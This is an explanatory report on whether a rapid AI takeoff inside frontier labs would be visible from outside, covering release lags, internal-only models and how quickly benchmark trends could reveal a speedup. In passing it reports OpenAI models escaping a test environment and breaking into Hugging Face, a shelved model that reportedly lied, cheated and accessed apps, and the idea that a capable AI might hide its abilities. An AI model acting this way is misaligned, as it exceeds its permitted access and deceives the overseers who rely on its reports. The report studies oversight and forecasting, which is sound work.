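# Whether a rapid AI takeoff would be visible from outside frontier labs

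## What a rapid takeoff is and what it would mean to see one

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last between a few months and about two years. Nobody knows whether one will happen, but most people who expect one think it would start inside a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies often use their newest models for their own research before selling them. If the models made that research much faster, the speedup could continue for months before it showed up in products, published papers or economic statistics, and people outside the company might learn of it late.

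I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes his prediction in its report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Good was speculating about machines nobody had, but labs already use AI to build AI. How far that goes and who would notice are open questions.

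### How AI could speed up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes AI research as a cycle with four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to test. They design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run the experiment, sometimes across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyze the results, which suggest the next ideas. AI research automation means AI systems doing work in this cycle that human researchers and engineers used to do. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that run the whole cycle.

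At the 2025 workshop, participants reported the biggest gains in engineering, especially coding. One successful researcher said the models could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier lab was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Choosing what to work on seemed harder to delegate to AI, though Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. Models have improved considerably since then.

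A rapid takeoff becomes possible when AI helps to improve AI. A model helps to find a better training method, the lab uses that method to train a better model, and the better model finds the next improvement sooner. Human experts take years to train, whereas a lab can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, day and night. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software version of this loop as the classic scenario. A software-only takeoff would come from better algorithms running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It would need no new buildings, which is one reason outsiders might miss it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a rough estimate of about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress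 more than ten years into the same period.

The loop may also lose momentum. Toner and colleagues describe four possible paths. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold. In the second, AI takes over the work but finds too few improvements to keep the loop going. In the third, AI automates coding and experiments but leaves some tasks to humans, whose pace limits overall progress. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. In the fourth, the research keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do. All four start the same way, with AI doing more and research going somewhat faster. The workshop concluded that new data might not settle which one is under way, because each camp can readily explain evidence that seems to contradict its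 view.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Progress speedup and researcher uplift are often confused. Progress speedup is the current rate of improvement in AI capabilities divided by the earlier rate, when humans did most of the work. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful output of research staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why uplift has to be much larger than the speedup it produces.

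Cotra starts with effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose chips and algorithms have each been contributing one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while chips grow as before, algorithms must contribute three units, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had been supplying two thirds of the growth, their progress would need to be 2.5 times faster. She estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

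Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experimental computing matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the rate with the same chips therefore takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about ten, but calls the figure very uncertain. It depends on the equal weighting. If labor counted for two thirds and computing for one third, tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times the labor instead of nine.

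By the same arithmetic, a lab whose researchers get twice as much done would see algorithmic progress rise by about 40%, and overall progress by only about 20% if algorithms supply half the growth. So a report that a lab's engineers have doubled their output suggests only a small speedup in progress. A doubling of progress itself is a much larger change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had access to the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic's progress had reached about twice its earlier pace.

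### Why the takeoff debate depends on visibility

Forecasters have argued for years about whether a takeoff would be fast or gradual. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for a gradual one, arguing that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world. He predicted that world economic output, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expects something closer to a jump. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The disagreement matters largely because of warning time. People would see a gradual takeoff coming and could test weaker systems and involve governments, whereas protections against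 a sudden one would have to be ready beforehand.

A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

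Even gradual progress may be hard to see from outside. In the exchange, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why smooth underlying progress might not look smooth to the public. Regulation can keep half-finished technology off the market, and a capable AI might hide what it can do. A more ordinary reason is internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. If a lab's research speeds up while it keeps releasing models at its usual interval, each release will be a bigger step than the last. Staff would see steady acceleration, while customers would see no change between releases and then a jump, a contrast that *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* draws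 in a reply to a skeptical reader.

Economic output may also lag behind progress inside the labs. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought that an AI able to do AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others thought that each new field would require its own data and trial and error. If the second group is right, labs could largely automate their research well before Christiano's four-year doubling began, and outsiders could learn little about the labs from his measure in the meantime.

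Fairly smooth public progress is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than people often suggest. It is evidence that no takeoff has begun only if a takeoff would have disrupted it by now. If the disruption takes nine months to become public, the public record gives no evidence about the last nine months. Smooth progress is even weaker evidence that a fast takeoff will never come, because Yudkowsky also expects steady growth right up to the break. In Alexander's words, slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff worlds "look the same until you are dead". When Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an earlier test, they eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and even there their estimates differed only a little.

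Alexander answers on the gradualists' behalf that someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs a positive reason to believe in a cliff just out of view. That seems fair for a traveler who can see where he is now, but outsiders see the progress that the labs had made some months ago.

### Who is outside, and what they need to know

Outsiders differ in what they can see. The general public sees released products, news reports and whatever companies choose to announce. Independent forecasters read the same material much more closely, and some have contacts inside the labs. Even people close to the evidence may not see it. Cotra is a colleague of the evaluators who studied Anthropic, but she did not see the unredacted version of their report and worked from the public text. Investors get disclosures backed by penalties under securities law. In its filing to go public,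 Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Such filings are public, so everyone else could read it too.

Rival companies know best how many chips and staff a given result should require, so they can infer more from a small clue. Competitors can also read anything the public can, so a lab that wants to keep its methods from them will keep the evidence from the public as well. A company can still brief a government agency in private. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed reports for governments and more general ones for the public, and Chan and colleagues would send some sensitive measurements only to auditors or key officials. A few officials could therefore see a takeoff that voters can't, or a competitor's research chief could recognize one that officials don't know about.

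Detecting a takeoff also differs from measuring it. An outsider detects one by learning that something unusual is going on, but measuring it requires telling whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3, 3 or 10, which call for quite different responses. Outsiders also need to know early enough to act. Toner and colleagues worry that faster progress would make it harder for people to "notice, understand, and intervene", and an outsider can notice a takeoff without being able to understand it or intervene. For example, a forecaster might be sure that a lab had sped up but have no idea by how much, and an exact measurement might come only from a historian, too late for anyone to act on it.

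### How to weigh a signal

How useful a signal is to an outsider depends on how late it arrives, how much more likely it is during a takeoff than otherwise, and how easily a company can hide it.

Delays in information matter more during a takeoff because more progress happens in the meantime. Outsiders who learn of developments six months late normally miss six months of progress. If progress is three times faster, they miss eighteen months' worth at the old pace, and if it is ten times faster, they miss five years' worth. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as possible leading indicators, since a model can do a task before a company relies on it for that task. They class hiring patterns as lagging indicators, since a lab could sideline its researchers before it changed whom it hired. Even benchmarks may give little warning, though, because AI may take over the hardest parts of research,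 such as setting its direction, only shortly before full automation.

The second property is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if a takeoff is under way divided by its probability if not. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% belief that a takeoff has begun, which is odds of 1 to 9. A signal that is three times as likely under a takeoff raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the belief to 25%, which still leaves "no takeoff" three times as probable. Excited posts from lab employees probably have a ratio not far above 1, because such posts would also appear without a takeoff. Several signals together can provide stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. A large chip order and a large power contract may both be for the same data center.

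The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on the absolute probabilities. Suppose the signal would appear in 60% of cases with a takeoff and 20% of cases without one. If it doesn't appear, a 10% belief in a takeoff drops to about 5%. If the figures are instead 6% and 2%, the ratio is still three and seeing the signal would still raise the belief to 25%, but not seeing it would lower the belief only to 9.6%. Smooth public progress is the absence of a signal, so how reassuring it is depends on how likely a takeoff would have been to disrupt that progress visibly.

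If a signal is easy to hide, both seeing it and not seeing it are weaker evidence. Suppose, in the 60% and 20% case, that the company hides the signal half the time when a takeoff is under way. The probability of seeing it during a takeoff then falls from 60% to 30%, and the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 3 to 1.5. Seeing the signal now raises the probability of a takeoff only to about 14%, and not seeing it lowers that probability only to about 9%. A lab can easily skip an evaluation or keep the result to itself. A data center the size of many football fields is much harder to hide, but a signal that is hard to hide can still be weak evidence. As *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, a data center that serves ordinary customers looks very much like one full of AI agents doing research.

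## How long models are used inside a company before release

Most people notice AI progress when a new model comes out, but by then the lab has usually been using it for some time. The release lag is the time between a model's first serious internal use and its public availability. Where companies have published dates, this lag has ranged from several weeks to more than a year.

### From training to general release

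During training, a lab saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, which staff can try before the final version exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanied the model, gives an unusually precise account of this stage. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review before widespread internal use. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026.

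Problems in training can delay this step. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure the machines involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger training runs until August 28. Such a pause slows the lab's own progress as well as the release, so it does little to widen the gap between the models available to staff and those available to the public.

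Staff can keep using a model during safety testing. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR objected that labs' safety policies focused on testing before public release, even though internal use comes earlier and has risks of its own. Testing takes longest when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and repairing the safeguards of GPT-5.6, its main model of summer 2026. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *AI's alarming new skill* that outside testers once had about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have five days.

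The lab also has to set a price and find enough chips to serve customers. Chips that serve customers aren't available for staff experiments, so a lab might delay releasing a very large model until it has more chips or a cheaper version. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol was the most powerful, and designed the smallest for speed and low cost.

Labs often give access in stages, and governments can lengthen this process. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, to about 20 companies approved by the US government. OpenAI limited access at the government's request but said that such an arrangement should not become the norm. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9, so the limited stage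 added 13 days.

Even a general release can be partial or temporary. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that companies have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK or not at all. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Customers regained access on July 1.

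### Lags in past and recent models

The best-known long lag was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after having it available internally for six months, according to Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck gives about seven months because he counts from the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training. He puts the lag at ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, so the ten months may include time when OpenAI had a promising method but no finished model. The lag for Voice Engine, an OpenAI system that imitates voices, was more than a year.

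The lag for Claude Mythos Preview was six or 15 weeks, depending on what counts as public. Anthropic published the model's test results and gave it to selected partners on April 7, 2026, six weeks after staff first used it. These partners maintained important software and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The public first got a model of this class when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a newer model, though, and had its own, shorter lag.

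Outsiders waited six weeks for information and 15 weeks for access. Information may be enough to detect a takeoff. Anyone who read the April results knew that Anthropic had a much stronger model than it was selling, but they had to rely on the company's tests. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count access for a few partners as public deployment, and argues that society learns what a model can really do only when many people use it.

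OpenAI probably had GPT-6 Astra internally for a month or more before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI had already run internal evaluations of the model. On September 1, OpenAI officials told Reuters that Astra was significantly more capable than the company's best public model, as Seetharaman reported. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew about Astra almost four weeks before anyone could buy it.

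Outsiders learned of another OpenAI model by accident. In July 2026, two of the company's models were taking a hacking test when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the other, which was not Astra, as "an even more capable pre-release model", and later as an internal-only research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the research model was mainly responsible for the break-in. The incident can't be used to measure the lag between internal use and release, but it proves that OpenAI was running a model stronger than its best public one in July.

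GPT-6.1 Astra has no lag either, because OpenAI shelved it. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but decided against it after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, but that decision alone does not stop staff from using it.

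The average lag before release looks shorter than it is because it can only be measured for released models. The average leaves out shelved and internal-only models, which stay inside the company longest.

### How much progress a lag hides

Any delay hides more progress during a speedup, and the release lag is no exception. If the lag is L months and the progress speedup is s, the public trails the lab on release day by

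hidden progress = s × L,

measured in months of progress at the old pace. With a lag of three months, the public trails by 3 months when s is 1, by 6 months when s is 2 and by 30 months when s is 10. The table shows how the result changes with the lag.

| Release lag | No speedup (s = 1) | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
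| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |

METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. At that pace, a 15-week lag before release would amount to about seven months of progress at the old pace. This is slightly more than the six months between GPT-4 and its release, when there was no comparable speedup. Labs could therefore release models sooner than they did in 2023 and still leave the public as far behind.

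If the speedup changes during the lag, s is its average over those months. For example, if it climbs evenly from 2 to 10 over a three-month lag, the average is 6 and the public trails by 18 months of progress. An outsider who knew only the starting speedup would multiply 2 by three months and estimate a gap of 6 months.

The formula also gives the gap on release day, when it is smallest. The gap then grows until the next release because the lab keeps working. Two months after a release with a three-month lag, the public is using a model that staff first used five months earlier. With a tenfold speedup, that puts the public 50 months of progress behind, measured at the old pace.

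If research sped up, a lab would have to release its models sooner to keep the public only three months of progress behind, measured at the earlier pace. The lag before release would have to fall to six weeks at double speed and about nine days at ten times the speed. AI could do some of the safety testing faster, but testing how people misuse a model or negotiating with a government may take as long as before. The lag could therefore stay at three months throughout a takeoff without any attempt at secrecy, and the public would then be years of progress behind.

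A change in the lag also distorts how fast progress looks from outside. If a lab doubles its pace and keeps its lag at three months, the public sees the pace double three months later. But if the lag then starts growing by half a month every month, the public sees only half a month of the lab's work each month. At double speed, that equals one month of progress at the old pace, so public progress looks normal again. After a year, the lag is nine months, and the public is behind by 18 months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders could detect the change if they knew when staff had started using each model, but companies don't always publish that date.

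A shrinking lag has the opposite effect. If a lab cuts its lag from six months to three over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in 12, which looks like a 25% speedup even if the research has not sped up. The effect has probably been small in recent years. The lag took more than three years to fall from six months for GPT-4 to 15 weeks for the Mythos class, which would add only about 7% to the apparent pace.

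### More computing for staff than for customers

Even with the same model, staff can do more than customers because they can run far more copies of it for longer. Stix and colleagues note that frontier labs give employees access to huge computing clusters, and expect AI systems that help train their successors to get large amounts of computing too. Customers pay for each use and face limits on how much they can run. Some products narrow the gap, such as GPT-5.6, which has a mode that splits a job among several copies of the model, but the customer still pays for every copy.

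Suppose a customer runs ten copies of a model for a day, while a lab runs ten thousand copies for a month. The lab gets 30,000 times as much work from the same model, but not 30,000 times as many discoveries, because copies duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips needed for experiments. Still, the lab can try thousands of approaches and keep the best, or leave a hard problem running for weeks. A customer who tests the model for an afternoon learns little about what it can do at that scale.

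Staff may also use a version with fewer restrictions. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and Stix and colleagues note that a lab can use a model internally before adding them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, is for a small number of trusted partners.

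When a request to Fable 5 appears to involve building frontier models, such as designing the software for a large training run, a safeguard passes it to an older and weaker model. Anthropic says that this should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and that it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may be less careful. But even after release, customers can't fully test the public model on the work that would drive a takeoff, or learn from it what the model can do for the lab that built it. Outside evaluators with special access can do more, and METR tested Mythos 5 before its release.

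### Whether the strongest models will be released

Stix and colleagues give an economic reason to expect that labs will never release some of their most advanced systems. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model could do their work, a lab could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling the model might seem small by comparison.

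They also argue that the first company to build human-level AI might take most of the market. A lab that expected this would have reason not to sell rivals a tool that helps them catch up. The company Safe Superintelligence has said its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it presumably won't sell the weaker models it builds along the way.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about incentives. It cites Gemini for Google, which is a coding assistant that only Google's engineers can use, and an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but would not be released for months. These examples show that labs keep some systems internal, but not that they will keep their best ones internal permanently. For example, a coding assistant trained on Google's own code would be of limited use to anyone else.

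The main reply is that labs have to release models quickly because they need revenue to pay for chips, and customers will go to a rival that offers a better model. Buck thinks this pressure has made labs release models fairly soon after finishing training and testing, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He guesses that access to a lab's private information would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate covers safety methods and company politics as well as new models. Buck already hears rumors and talks to people at the labs, so most people would be further behind.

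The cases from 2026 mostly support the reply. OpenAI released Astra within a month of saying it might have critical hacking abilities, and outside testers have less time because companies are in a hurry. OpenAI also planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping its best models for itself. When companies did withhold a model, they usually cited safety, and sometimes a government had asked for or ordered the delay. The Hugging Face model is the best evidence for Apollo's view, since it was stronger than anything OpenAI sold and the company called it internal-only. But a research model may be an experiment whose improvements go into later products, and OpenAI had first called this one "pre-release".

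Neither side of this argument considered that a company could release a model but restrict its uses. Anthropic sells Fable 5 but blocks some of the uses that would help a competitor build frontier models. Competition could therefore keep new models coming out while the abilities that matter most for a takeoff stay inside the labs.

Lags are short now, but they may also grow. Labs release quickly when their rivals are close behind, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had overtaken Anthropic's best models. Buck expects the pressure to release quickly to ease if one company pulls ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its research, and Apollo largely agrees. A company in that position would have a larger speedup and less reason to release, so both terms of the formula would rise. If the speedup went from 2 to 10 and the lag from three months to six, the public would go from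 six months behind to five years behind.

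## How soon a speedup would show in public benchmark scores

Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its scores with years of earlier results. If AI progress sped up, new models should beat old ones by more than the past trend predicts. But scores are noisy and major releases are months apart, so outsiders would probably need most of a year to confirm that the pace of progress had doubled.

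### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because almost every model fails it at first and almost every new model gets nearly full marks within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Two models with no test in common can still be compared, because the scores of other models that took both tests show which test is harder.

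Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of about 145, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the benchmark results. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, and gives every other model a range of plausible scores.

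Epoch doesn't use release dates to calculate the scores, so nothing forces them to rise steadily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, still found that the best models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since 2023. The yearly gain was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Faster progress would make this line steeper. If the gain went from 15 points a year to 30, the measured speedup would be a factor of two.

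This assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how much better. If so, a change of slope has no clear meaning. Ho and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. They found that each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points, though the number varies between model families. A doubled slope would then mean that effective compute was multiplying twice as fast, but it wouldn't show that the models' usefulness was growing twice as fast.

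### One-off jumps and faster trends

A model can score above the trend because of a one-off jump or because progress has sped up. A lab gets a jump if it trains an unusually large model or adopts a method that its rivals already use. After a jump, the lab's later models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If progress has sped up, the gap between new models and the old trend keeps growing.

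One new model's score isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a model scores 6 points above a trend of 15 points a year. After a one-time jump, a model released a year later would also be about 6 points above the old trend. If the rate had risen to 29 points a year, the later model would be 20 points above it.

Jumps can also come from delayed work. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) replied that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, and that ordinary research from that period had then produced its gains all at once.

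A jump and a faster trend can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of the measures, including the ECI, reasoning models such as o1 started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

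Even a lasting change of slope may have little to do with AI research automation. After METR reported on Anthropic's speedup, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's trend had steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's speedup might therefore be the same gain that OpenAI got from training models to reason, a year later. If so, it is weak evidence of a takeoff, because it would probably have happened without one.

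### How many releases it takes to detect a speedup

The following example uses invented but plausible numbers. A new top model comes out every two months, and random noise typically moves each ECI score by 3 points. At a known date, the slope rises from 15 to 29 points a year. An outsider fits a straight line to the n models released since then. The standard error, which is the typical error that noise causes in the estimated slope, is

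standard error = noise / (spacing × √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

With five releases, the square root is √10, or about 3.16. The releases are a sixth of a year apart, so the standard error of the slope is about 5.7 points a year. The slope has risen by 14 points a year, or about 2.5 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time.

| Releases since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error (points a year) | Change in standard errors |
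|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The release lag adds to this delay. If the lag is three months, the outsider has five releases about 11 months after the speedup began inside the lab. By then the lab has made as much progress as it would have made in about 21 months at the old pace.

Outsiders would detect a larger speedup sooner. If the slope rose tenfold, to 150 points a year, they would need only two releases to detect the change, roughly five months after it began. But in those five months the lab would have made as much progress as it used to make in 50.

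In practice, the wait would be longer because outsiders wouldn't know when the change happened. If they tested many possible dates, they would be more likely to find one after which the slope looked steep by chance. With ten dates, the risk of a false alarm could rise from less than 1% to as much as 7%, so they would need stronger evidence.

The old slope is uncertain too. If the outsider estimated it from eight earlier releases with the same spacing and noise, its standard error is 2.8 points a year. Combining this with the new slope's error gives a standard error of 6.3 for the change in slope, so the change after five releases is only 2.2 standard errors. A sixth release, two months later, would raise that to 2.7.

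Ho and colleagues' method was faster in simulations, detecting a doubling within two or three months when noise was moderate. But their example set-up had 600 models over ten years, or about five a month. The method also gave many false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none. Even if it never missed a real speedup, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise the probability of a takeoff from 10% to 23%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter post about the work, adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, whereas the simulated ones were sudden.

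When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, they found that progress had become 1.95 times faster in April 2024, just below their threshold of two for a detection. METR's separate measure, based on how long a task takes a skilled person, showed a possible speedup at about the same time. METR flagged it in 2025, but its main estimate of the pace changed only with an update in 2026, as *METR Time Horizons* reports. One reason for such delays, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, is that the error ranges on METR's chart are too wide to show a trend over several months, though the chart does show one over several years. The ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

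### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a possible acceleration, measured with the AECI, the company's internal version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic and Epoch share too few tests for their scores to be directly comparable.

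Anthropic calculated the speedup by dividing the slope after a chosen model by the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.86. With the break at the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a speedup of 4.28. The larger figure depends heavily on two models released two months apart. With the noise assumed in the example above, even a slope of 67 points a year would be only about two standard errors from the earlier slope.

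In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on the AECI, but was roughly on trend on the public index. Epoch had no official score for the model, so the public-index result came from outsiders who had converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because the AECI contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. He gave the AECI more weight because he thinks coding matters more for automating AI research.

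Tests of hacking ability also disagreed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* replied that Mythos was almost exactly on trend in a Microsoft test, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had tied it in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump on the AECI. It might have been chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind on the public index. The company might have used an unusually large amount of computation. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested that it was about five times larger. The model might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster progress would continue. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found chance,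 catching up or a large training run most plausible. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, but that it couldn't publish the details.

He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It scored about 1 point above the old AECI trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was less capable, so its score couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models were still improving faster. But if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, outsiders would have seen only Opus 4.7 and concluded that nothing had changed.

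The public scores had still not settled the question in November. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of improvement. He had always doubted this view and thought the unreleased models in METR's new AECI chart ruled it out. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's chart fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, but warned that the pattern might still be noise. The Opus models had recently been improving faster than the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic could now train them on Mythos's output. This catching up has to slow once the smaller models get close to the larger ones.

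Seven months after the announcement, people who had only public scores could still reasonably disagree about whether progress had sped up. The outsider in the invented example would have been in much the same position.

### Why benchmarks could miss a takeoff

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, a problem researchers call saturation. On ARC-AGI, the formula gives a score of 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 and 48% for one with an ECI of 145. Going from 160 to 165 raises the score only from 96% to 98%, and a few mistakes in a benchmark's answer key could hide a difference that small. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score on the index less certain.

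A takeoff would make benchmarks saturate much faster. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which takes about ten months at 15 points a year. A tenfold speedup would cut that to about one month, so a benchmark could be out of date before its designers finished it. Harder benchmarks help only once some models do fairly well on them, because nobody can estimate their difficulty accurately until then.

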